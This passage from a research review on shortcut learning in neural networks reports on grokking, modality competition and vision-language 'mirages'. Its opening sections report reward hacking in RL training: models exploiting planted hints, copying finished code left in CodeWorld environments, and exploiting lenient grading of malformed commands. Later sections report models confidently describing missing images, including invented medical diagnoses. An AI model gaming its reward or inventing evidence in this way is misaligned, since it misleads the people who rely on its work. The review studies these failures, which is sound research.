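| Programming | 19.6 | 16.2 | 36.5 |

The early measurements come from step 10 for mathematics and step 20 for programming. In both tasks, the model ended far below the one trained without the loophole. It also ended below its own earlier score, so the loophole did more than stop its progress. The large fall in the mathematics score may overstate how much ability the model lost. A model that could solve a problem but followed a wrong hint would fail the check, so the 5.7% reflects more how often the model worked independently of the hint than how well it could do without one.

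Wang and colleagues recovered some of the independent problem-solving, at least from an early point, by fine-tuning the model from step 10 on a selection of its own correct answers. They chose the answers by comparing the gradients each would produce, because answers that exploit the hint tend to produce different gradients from answers that don't. The rate of real solutions in mathematics rose from 30.5% to 37.1%. A random selection of correct answers, which included more hacks, raised it only to 32.0%, and in programming a random selection lowered the rate from 19.6% to 15.9%.

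Another test used multiple-choice logic questions that contained no hidden answer. The loophole was that the model could reach the right option by guessing or through a faulty argument. Continued training lowered test accuracy from 45.6% to 44.3%, a difference of about three of the 230 test questions. This is evidence that progress stopped, but not that the skill declined. There was no matched run without guessing, so the loophole may not be the cause. Fine-tuning on answers selected by the gradient method raised accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for randomly selected answers, so the model still had room to improve.

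### Copied code in a large training run

These experiments planted the loophole or chose a task known to have one. In larger training runs, loopholes can appear by accident. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed partly at Huawei, that trains one model on programming, computer administration and office tasks. It uses a method related to GRPO that compares each attempt's score with the average score of the other attempts at the same task.

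In the CodeWorld programming tasks, the model has to add a feature to an existing program. Some environments still contained a copy of the finished code. In one early run, the model copied this code in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so an attempt that copied was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't.

Honest rewards were scarce at this point. In an initial screening, a different model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the CodeWorld tasks. On tasks like these, copying could turn a group of eight failures into one with a clear signal in favour of copying. Zhang and colleagues removed the copies once they had found them, but didn't measure whether copying had slowed the model's progress in writing code. The shares therefore show only how much of the reward went to the hack.

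In another reported case, lenient grading coincided with a loss of skill. The model had to issue commands in a fixed format to complete office tasks, and a language model helped grade the results. One attempt received the full reward even though the system had rejected 90 malformed commands over 144 turns. Two training steps later, the system rejected commands on 94.3% of turns, and the reward soon collapsed.

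Zhang and colleagues blame the grading, which didn't penalize malformed commands enough. Three times, they resumed training from an earlier saved version of the model, with stricter rules each time. Under the last set of rules, the first malformed command ended an attempt with no reward, and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. They had also shortened the attempts along the way, so it's unclear how much of the recovery came from the stricter grading.

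## When a cheap strategy gives way to a better one, and when it persists

Some models learn a harder skill after finding a shortcut that scores well, and sometimes the shortcut helps. These cases test the four-premise argument, which predicts that a model with little left to gain will keep its shortcut.

### Easy steps towards a hard rule

Suppose a network receives 30 numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, and has to output the product of the first ten. This is parity in another notation, so a network that has learned to use only some of the ten numbers, even nine, does no better than guessing.

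A *staircase function* adds up products that grow by one number at a time:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network on a ten-term staircase and on its last term alone, which is the product of all ten numbers. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, including the last term, and picked up the terms in order from shortest to longest. It learned nothing useful when trained on the last term alone.

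The difference comes from the gradients. In the three-number version, a hidden unit starts with small weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on its three inputs. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the gradient on w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃, because x₁ is informative only in combination with the other two inputs. With starting weights of 0.01, that product is 0.0001, so w₁ hardly moves. In the staircase, x₁ helps predict the target by itself, so w₁ grows at once. The term x₁x₂ then gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, and x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a gradient proportional to w₁w₂, so each weight that grows makes the next one easier to learn.

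Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, showed that this is possible only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ qualifies, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because its last term adds two. They proved that very wide two-layer networks that see each example once can learn nearly all functions with this property from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, while functions without it require more.

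In later work, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call the largest number of new inputs that the network must discover at once the *leap*. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as

d^max(leap, 2),

where d is the number of inputs. With 30 inputs, that is 900 for a staircase and about 600 trillion for the ten-number product, leaving out constant factors. They have proved a version of this only for two-layer networks and a limited class of functions.

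Frydenlund's remedies for the path-star task resemble a staircase, since finding a nearby goal is a step towards finding a distant one. But the easy terms of a staircase differ from shortcuts because each is part of the correct answer, so learning one doesn't compete with learning the harder terms. It also improves the score only a little, since a network that has learned only x₁ still leaves nine tenths of the variation in the ten-term target unexplained.

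Learning an easy solution first does not always help a model learn a better one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depended on the one before. As usual, the models learned to predict from token frequencies first and from the preceding token later, but the researchers found evidence that the simpler solution may have delayed the better one.

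### When the general rule needs less weight

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then begins to generalize long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. A standard example is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113.

Memorizing is a shortcut here because it works perfectly on the training pairs but is useless on other pairs. It brings the training loss close to zero, so once a network has memorized the pairs, further training should barely push it toward learning addition.

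Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason is weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Memorizing and adding can both make the loss on the training examples very small, but one may need larger weights than the other. The paper calls a strategy more *efficient* if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Memorizing requires larger weights with every extra training example, while the rule for addition covers new examples without larger weights. Above some critical number of examples, the rule is more efficient, and the network can reduce the penalty by relying more on the rule and less on memorization. The change comes late because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

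In a small simulation, grokking appeared only when the general rule was more efficient than memorization and the network learned it more slowly. The network never learned the rule if it was less efficient, and it generalized from the start if it learned both equally fast.

The theory also predicted two behaviours that nobody had reported. First, a network that has learned to add should go back to memorizing if it then trains on too few examples. One-layer transformers did this, and their accuracy on new pairs fell sharply to nearly zero once the dataset was below a critical size. As predicted, changing the strength of weight decay did not change the critical size. The second prediction was less definite, that near this size a network might settle into a mixture of memorizing and using the rule. Varma and colleagues saw this clearly in at least 6 of 200 runs.

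Early learning didn't determine the outcome in this task, since even a network that had already learned the better strategy went back to memorizing when the data favoured that.

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly and less often, so weight decay is not the full explanation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient solutions.

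Under the same theory, however, adding data doesn't make a shortcut such as colour less efficient if it always matches the label, because colour then works on new training examples as well as shape does. If colour also gives a stronger signal for the same weight, weight decay will favour it. This is why weight decay turned a delay into a lasting reduction in the small model of gradient starvation. More data makes a shortcut less efficient only if the shortcut has exceptions, which the network then has to memorize.

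*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) tested weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an added shortcut that matched the label 95% of the time. The networks kept relying on the shortcut when weight decay was weakest and had trouble learning at all when it was strongest. Accuracy on clean pictures peaked at about 58% at intermediate strengths, so weight decay can help against a shortcut that sometimes fails, but only at the right strength. Even then, the networks still used the shortcut, scoring 0.7 on the paper's measure of reliance, compared with 1.0 when the shortcut always matched the label.

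### Strategies that compete and share parts

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied how this ability competes with memorizing in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. The third character always matched one of the first two, and every character kept the same label throughout training.

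The model could solve the task by finding the matching character in the prompt and copying its label, which is in-context learning. It could also memorize which label went with the third character and look for that label in the prompt. Only in-context learning would still work if the characters had new labels.

The model first used in-context learning, the more flexible skill, then switched to the narrower memory strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. By the end, it scored 98.7% on prompts that contained the right label but no matching character. When the experimenters swapped the two labels in the prompt, the model answered from memory instead of following the prompt.

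Matching different drawings of the same character may be harder than remembering a fixed label. When the researchers trained models with exactly the same drawing in the prompt and the question, in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer model.

Although the two strategies competed for the model's first layer, they used nearly the same second layer. To test whether this overlap helped the model learn the in-context strategy, Singh and colleagues trained a new model on data that required in-context learning. It learned slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights of a model that had ended up with the memory strategy. In-context learning was therefore easier to learn when the memory strategy was also available.

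The researchers repeated the test with weights from a model that had trained only on the memory strategy. These weights helped only if the model had seen between about 10 million and 32 million sequences when they were taken.

A fully formed memory strategy also blocked in-context learning. The researchers trained models on only the memory strategy, then moved them to the original data, where both strategies work. Models moved early used in-context learning for a while, but those moved late never did, even though a fresh model readily learned it from the same data. This is strong evidence that one strategy can prevent another from forming, at least in a small transformer.

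Singh and colleagues describe the competition with a simple model whose loss is

(L₁ + μ) × L₂ + a penalty for using both strategies at once.

Here L₁ is the error of in-context learning, L₂ is the error of the memory strategy, and μ is a small disadvantage that in-context learning can't remove. The pressure to learn the memory strategy is proportional to L₁ + μ, so it falls as in-context learning improves. If μ is zero, the pressure disappears and in-context learning stays. If μ is above zero, some pressure remains, and in the simulation the memory strategy eventually took over. A small loss gap therefore delays the switch to the memory strategy but doesn't prevent it.

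Weight decay may favour in-context learning. Varma and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Singh and colleagues in which in-context learning faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Varma and colleagues suggest that in-context learning is the more efficient strategy when there is enough data, just as learning to add is more efficient than memorising answers in grokking.

### What early training leaves behind

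Psychologists use the term *Einstellung effect* for cases where a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, propose the Einstellung Rigidity Index to look for something similar in networks that learn one task after another. It compares a network that has already learned an earlier task with one that starts from scratch, using three measurements:

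- **Adaptation delay:** how much longer the experienced network takes to reach a chosen accuracy on the new task. A negative value means that it learns faster.
- **Performance deficit:** how far its final accuracy falls below that of the network trained from scratch.
- **Relative shortcut reliance:** how much more accuracy it loses when the experimenters cover up the shortcut.

The warning sign is a network that learns faster and scores at least as well, but depends more on the shortcut.

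In one experiment, an image classifier first learned eight categories of photographs without any added shortcut. It then learned four new categories, two of which had a shortcut, a small magenta square in the corner of every picture. The experiment tested whether earlier training makes a network more likely to rely on a new shortcut. It couldn't test whether a shortcut carries over from one task to the next, because the square appeared only in the second task.

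That didn't happen. On the categories with the square, the network trained from scratch scored 62.8% with the square visible and 60.8% with a black patch covering it. With four of the five methods for learning tasks in sequence, the experienced networks scored between 60.0% and 60.6% with the square visible, and between 67.6% and 69.5% with it covered. They also usually reached moderate accuracy sooner. Gu and Shi conclude that the pattern "does not indicate Einstellung-like rigidity", but parts of their text contradict the summary table these figures come from.

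The fifth method, which rehearses the old task with generated pictures, did much worse, at 38.1% with the square and 50.2% without it. Gu and Shi attribute this to rigidity, but the network wasn't relying on the square.

This is weak evidence either way, because the experiment used one network design and four runs, and the square was a poor shortcut. The square appeared in both categories, so its presence didn't distinguish them, and the network trained from scratch gained only two points from it. A better test would put a strong shortcut in the first task, then measure how well the network learns a second task where the shortcut fails.

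*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to such a test. When texture was a very reliable clue early in training, networks often failed on pictures where texture and object pointed to different answers. Making texture less reliable early on reduced or delayed these failures, but later fine-tuning on data full of shortcuts quickly removed the benefit. We can't tell from this whether the effects of bad early training are as easy to remove.

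Small networks may not fully recover from early training on the wrong task. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers for 30,000 updates on pictures with random labels, then for another 120,000 updates, three quarters of which used the real task. Small networks ended up less accurate than matched networks that had trained on the real task from the start, even though they had mostly forgotten the random labels by then. Wide networks showed almost no difference.

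Small networks also reused more of the hidden units that had been most active on the random labels. Harwani and Zheng suggest that larger networks can learn the new task with other units. Reuse thus seems to help when the existing parts suit the new task, as they did for in-context learning, and to hurt otherwise.

Their experiments with language models are harder to interpret. Models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters spent half their training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, then trained mostly on English. They ended up worse at English than models that had started with English. But those models saw about 2.3 times as much English overall, which could explain at least part of the gap, although according to the paper each half was mostly long enough for training to level off.

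Post-training may also have lasting effects of this kind. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studied DPO with different values of β, a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01 did worse on logic than models trained only for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The first group also trained for twice as long, so the extra training may have caused the difference. A comparison with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would help settle this.

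Early training can also leave traces that do no visible harm. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different histories reached similar accuracy, but their inner layers still differed after 50,000 updates on the same data. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that later tasks tended to change a network's representations along directions set by its earliest tasks. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models kept hidden structure from a language no longer in their input, and argues that this structure could support later learning. A lasting trace of a shortcut therefore doesn't show by itself that the shortcut still blocks learning.

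### Conditions for replacement

Four conditions seem to make a better strategy more likely to replace a shortcut. None of these experiments varies all four together, and most use small networks, so it is still a conjecture that the conditions jointly predict what happens in large models.

**Models can reuse what they learned for the shortcut when learning the harder skill.** Staircase functions and the shared second layer show that this can help, but it isn't necessary. In *Complexity Matters*, the shortcut and the intended feature depended on separate digits, and networks learned both with largely separate groups of neurons. When the shortcut was strong, the networks kept it alongside the intended feature.

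**A shortcut can give way to a better strategy when something in training works against it.** There is strong evidence that weight decay works against memorization in modular addition. Its effect on other shortcuts depends on whether the shortcut or the intended skill needs smaller weights. Weight decay may often favour the intended skill in large language models or image models, but this is a conjecture.

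**A better strategy is more likely to replace a shortcut when the shortcut's remaining errors are common enough to matter.** In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, accuracy on clean pictures was 74.8% when the shortcut's correlation with the label was 0.8, 58.5% when it was 0.95, and 10.2%, about chance, when it was perfect. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) similarly proves that, in a simple task, the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

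A few examples where the shortcut fails can be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, if it keeps seeing new examples. The networks in *Complexity Matters* eventually learned the intended feature perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. The paper's theory gives the same small remaining signal as the earlier logistic-loss calculation.

But a model that often makes errors doesn't always learn a better strategy. Models on the path-star task got most paths wrong and still didn't learn to search. Noise can also hide the better feature. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network classified coloured digits by colour at first and later mostly by the digit itself, but adding noise to the pictures could keep it relying mainly on colour.

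**Training lasts long enough.** Grokking and the 99% shortcut both show that, in a short run, a delay in learning the harder skill can look like a permanent failure to learn it. Longer training helps only if it favours the intended skill, and in the experiments with handwritten characters it caused the skill to disappear.

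## How models given images and text come to ignore the images

Researchers noticed early that models for visual question answering often worked from the question and made little use of the picture, so they built datasets that lower the scores of models that do this. Goyal and colleagues built a balanced dataset that became known as VQA v2. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues released VQA-CP, which reshuffles the questions so that the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" to every question about sport therefore loses points. Models that had done well on the original dataset did much worse on the reshuffled one.

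A drop in accuracy on VQA-CP doesn't show whether a model never learned to read the images or could read them but gave more weight to the question. A model that can already read images may only need a change that makes it rely on them, whereas one that can't must first learn how.

### A small lead at the start

A *modality* is a kind of input, such as images, text or sound. Training a network on two modalities sometimes gives a worse result than training it on the better one alone, even though the second modality adds information. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation.

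Their network has a small *encoder* for each modality, which turns the input into features. Both encoders add to the score of each class, and all weights start at random values. As in other networks with a hidden layer, a head start matters a great deal. If Γ is the strongest response of any unit in an encoder to the feature that marks a class, each training step increases Γ by roughly

ηAΓ^(q−1),

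where η is the learning rate, A depends on how strongly the feature shows up in the data, and q is at least 3.

With q = 3, the speed of learning is proportional to the square of Γ. Suppose that the two features are equally strong, and that Γ starts at 0.011 for the images and 0.010 for the text. When Γ reaches 1 for the images, it has only reached about 0.10 for the text. If both start ten times smaller, it has only reached 0.011 for the text at that point, so a 10% lead has grown to a 90-fold one. By then the image encoder can classify most training examples, and the rest of the process resembles gradient starvation.

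The modality that the network learns properly can differ from class to class. A modality with stronger features is usually learned for more classes, but the random starting weights give even a much weaker one some chance. The joint network fits all its training examples, although for each class only one of its encoders has learned the feature properly.

This can make a network trained on both images and text less accurate than one trained on images alone. Suppose the images are uninformative in 2% of examples and the text in 6%, and the joint network learns to use only the images for 70% of the classes and only the text for the rest. According to the theorem, its error rate is about 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%, compared with 2% for the image-only network. A network that had learned to use both for every class would fail only when both were uninformative, which might be about one example in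 a thousand.

The proof assumes single-layer encoders, features that don't overlap between classes, and *late fusion*, in which the network combines the modalities only by adding up their contributions. It also assumes that both encoders start from random weights, and Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude pretrained encoders. Most current vision-language models combine a pretrained image encoder with a pretrained language model. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, and treating the language model's pretraining as a large head start for the text is only an analogy.

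### Sound against video

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this competition in real networks in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*. One of their datasets, CREMA-D, contains recordings of actors speaking, and the task is to recognize which of six emotions their speech expresses. They trained separate networks on the sound and the video, then a joint late-fusion network on both. They could also score each modality's contribution to the joint network separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is about 17.

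| Training | Both together | Sound only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | – | 62.6 | 75.9 |
| Joint network | 61.1 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Joint network, rebalanced | 78.5 | 48.6 | 57.9 |

The joint network learned the sound almost as well as a network trained on sound alone, but it learned very little from the video, even though the video was more informative. A separate network trained only on video shows that the same kind of encoder could learn the video when it had no sound to compete with. Without that comparison, we couldn't claim that joint training blocked the learning. The sound is not strictly a shortcut, since recognizing emotion in a voice is part of what the designers wanted, but it had the same effect on the learning of the video as a shortcut would.

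In the last row, the researchers compared sound and video at every training step and weakened the updates for whichever was further ahead than usual. The video contribution rose from 22.7% to 57.9%, and the full network outperformed both separate networks. The sound was available throughout, so reducing its lead was enough for the network to learn much of the video skill.

One can look for an unused video skill in the joint network's last hidden layer. Li and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the separate video network's answers from this layer. The probe explained about a quarter of the variation in those answers, but only about 1% in a second design that merges sound and video earlier. This suggests the skill hardly formed. But information could have been lost between the video encoder and the last layer, so a probe on the encoder itself would be more convincing.

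Two modalities can compete without either one dominating. On AVE, a dataset of events that are both visible and audible, separate networks trained on sound or video each scored about 65%. A joint network scored 52.6% from the sound and 50.2% from the video, both lower than the separate networks, but 76.0% from the two together. On AV-MNIST, which pairs distorted images with sounds, the joint network learned almost nothing from the sound during roughly the first nine passes through the data and then began to learn from it, so stopping training at that point would have wrongly suggested that the network could not learn from the sound.

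### A number added to every picture

In these experiments, the networks learned from scratch. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave the same shortcut to a model trained from scratch and to a pretrained one, and got quite different results.

Both models learn to match pictures with captions. The researchers trained VSE++, a fairly small model, from scratch. They only fine-tuned CLIP, a much larger model already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. They gave each training picture its own number, drew the number across the top of the picture in handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each of the picture's captions. A model could then find the right caption by comparing numbers, whatever the picture showed.

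The score is the sum of six percentages, so its maximum is 600. Three of them measure how often the right match comes first, in the top five and in the top ten when searching for captions with a picture, and the other three measure the same when searching for pictures with a caption. All the scores in the table come from tests without numbers.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers |
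|---|---|---|
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |

When the test included the numbers, all these models scored perfectly. Without them, VSE++ did about as well as random matching, because it had learned nothing useful except how to read the digits. The same model learned to match pictures and captions when trained without the numbers, so this is a very clear case of blocked acquisition.

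Bleeker and colleagues tested whether the numbers did harm simply by covering part of the picture. They trained models with numbers on only the pictures or only the captions, so the numbers couldn't help with matching. CLIP did as well as it had without numbers, and VSE++ did only slightly worse in one case.

Fine-tuning with the numbers made CLIP worse at matching pictures and captions than it was before, so the shortcut displaced a skill the model already had. CLIP kept much more of this skill on Flickr30k than on MS-COCO. The researchers describe the original features as suppressed, but they didn't probe the model to see whether these features were still there.

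A number that always identifies the right caption leaves a loss gap of zero, so VSE++ could not lower its loss by learning anything else. With a second loss that required the model to preserve each caption's meaning, VSE++ reached 274.6 on Flickr30k even though the numbers were still in the training data, but only 71.3 on MS-COCO. Natural shortcuts are rarely this reliable, and these models did use the pictures, if only to read the digits. The experiment shows how far a shortcut can block a skill in an extreme case, and that pretraining can leave a model with some ability that doesn't depend on the shortcut.

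### Answers about missing pictures

Large commercial models are harder to study because outsiders can't retrain them with and without a shortcut. But outsiders can test them with the picture left out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with several leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Researchers began by sending models 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" without a picture and without mentioning that it was missing. On average, the models described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, most of them did so between 90% and 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide,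 GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle. The researchers call such an answer a *mirage*.

The invented medical images tended to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common answers. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so it was somewhat reasonable for the model to answer as if there were one.

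A model could make full use of every picture it receives and still describe one that isn't there, because ordinary training data contain no examples with a missing picture. A mirage therefore doesn't show that the model ignores real pictures. Measuring how much the pictures contribute requires comparing the model's scores with and without them.

### What a model scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). The others were MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two collections of questions about videos. For each model and benchmark, they calculated a *mirage score*:

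mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

Each model averaged between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

These figures include lucky guesses. All the VQA-RAD questions in this test had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though it made no use of the text. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing would correct for this.

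The paper gives enough detail to do this for three of the models on three benchmarks. The chance rate is 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% on the version of MMMU-Pro in this test, which has four. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
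| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

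After the correction, the text still accounts for about half or somewhat more of the above-chance scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro without the images and higher with them. So newer models don't necessarily depend more on the text.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. These figures may come from a separate run.

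The wording of the prompt also affects text-only accuracy. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, leaving out the image without saying so gave better results in 23 subjects, while asking for a guess gave better results in only five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image is present draws on hidden regularities that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. That is possible, but an instruction to guess could also make a model more cautious or lead it to reason less, and they tested only one model. Whatever the cause, a prompt that asks for a guess can underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

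Models may answer some questions correctly from the text alone because their pretraining data included those questions or similar ones. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro, when given no images, was more accurate if it was told which dataset the questions came from.

### First place on chest X-rays without seeing one

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the scans from 100,000 of its training questions and used the remaining text to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that can't process images. On held-out questions, the model outperformed all the large multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

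This shows that the questions and answer options contain a strong shortcut, and that a model can learn it from examples. It is much weaker evidence about whether the other models could read X-rays. A radiologist or a general-purpose model doesn't normally practise on 100,000 questions from the same source before the test, and this practice teaches the hidden patterns. To find out whether the shortcut stops a model from learning to read X-rays, one would fine-tune a model that accepts images, using the same questions and their scans, and then test it on questions without the patterns.

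### The questions that text could not answer

The same paper also has good evidence that these models can use images. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images. This left 23% of MicroVQA, 26% of MedXpertQA-MM and 25% of MMMU-Pro. Many of the removed questions may have needed the image, since at least one of three models guessing at random would be right on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones. The remaining questions are more useful, because none of the three models had answered them correctly from the text alone.

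With the images restored, the models scored between 67.1% and 72.8% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, where chance is 25%. They could hardly have done that without using the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, they scored between 39.1% and 52.3%, also well above chance (20%). Any shortcuts the models picked up in training hadn't stopped them from learning to read many kinds of picture.

On MicroVQA, however, the scores were 15.4%, 22.1% and 23.2%, about what guessing would give. Perhaps the models never learned to read microscope images at this level. But the filter also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong option or whose answer key is wrong, and a model could fail on both even if it could read the image. With only 240 questions left, such questions could affect the scores a lot. Telling these explanations apart would require new questions about the same images, with no helpful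 or misleading clues in the text.

### Traces inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour inside models that do have the picture. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, each question once with the picture and once without. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, the answer given with the picture counted as a mirage. If the model said it couldn't answer without the picture, its answer with the picture counted as grounded. They excluded all other cases.

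They then trained probes to predict this label from the model's activations. A probe might succeed just by recognizing a question's topic, so the researchers reworded each question in four ways and looked for pairs where one wording produced a mirage and the other didn't. On radiology questions, a simple probe was 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance was 50%. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy was between 57% and 68%.

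The label is the weak point. A model that reads the picture correctly will often give the same answer that it guessed correctly without the picture, and that answer would then be mislabeled as a mirage. On a yes-or-no question, even two unrelated answers agree about half the time. The activations may also contain little useful information beyond what is in the wording of the answers. On the medical exam questions, a classifier given only the words of Ovis's answers scored 66.7%, and the probe scored 68.0%.

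Another type of probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the picture, and its accuracy reached 98%. But the label it predicts comes from comparing the model's answers in those same two conditions. If the model answers in one condition and refuses in the other, its activations will differ a lot, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model uses pictures.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from what the text suggests and doesn't use its visual representations. In the other, it forms an internal picture of something that isn't there and answers from that. To see where the text alone could be enough, they measured how much the question raises the probability that the model gives to the right answer:

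ln p(right answer | question) − ln p(right answer | empty prompt).

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On the radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so the question typically made the right answer about a third less probable. The researchers therefore think that mirages in radiology mostly involve an imagined picture.

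The two kinds would need different remedies, since removing giveaway text should help with the first but might do nothing for an imagined picture. But the evidence for the distinction is indirect. If a mixture of the two kinds made the probes less accurate, training separate probes on questions that do and don't need an image should have helped, and it didn't. The abstract presents the distinction as a finding, while the limitations section calls it a hypothesis. Testing it properly would require changing the activations in question and seeing whether the answers change.

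The researchers found no trace of the mirage label in the image encoder or in the *projector*, the small component that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take in. The difference between a mirage and a grounded answer therefore seems to arise in the language model, though this is only a hint, given the doubts about the label.

### Unlearned or unused

A more direct way to detect unused visual information is to give the image encoder and the complete model the same task. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this with tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. Simple readouts from the encoders did much better than the complete models, which scored near chance. The researchers found that the visual information remained accessible throughout the model, but the language model made poor use of it.

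A model can leave visual information unused in two ways. It may be able to answer from the image but rely on the text when the text suggests a likely answer. Or the encoder may supply the right information, but the language model has never learned to use it for that task. In the second case, the model still lacks the skill and fails even when the text doesn't suggest an answer. The near-chance results on depth and matching look like this second case. They also don't show that a shortcut caused the failure, since the language model may have had too few training examples that required judging depth.

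Ahmed and colleagues' experiments show that a little training can be enough to make models use the visual information they already have. Their method used only 3,000 questions, each paired with its proper picture, a black image, a wrong picture of the same kind and a picture of another kind. It taught ten open models to decline when the picture didn't fit, and made them much less likely to answer as if an unsuitable picture supported the question. The team left the image encoders unchanged and adjusted only the projector and a small set of added weights in the language model.

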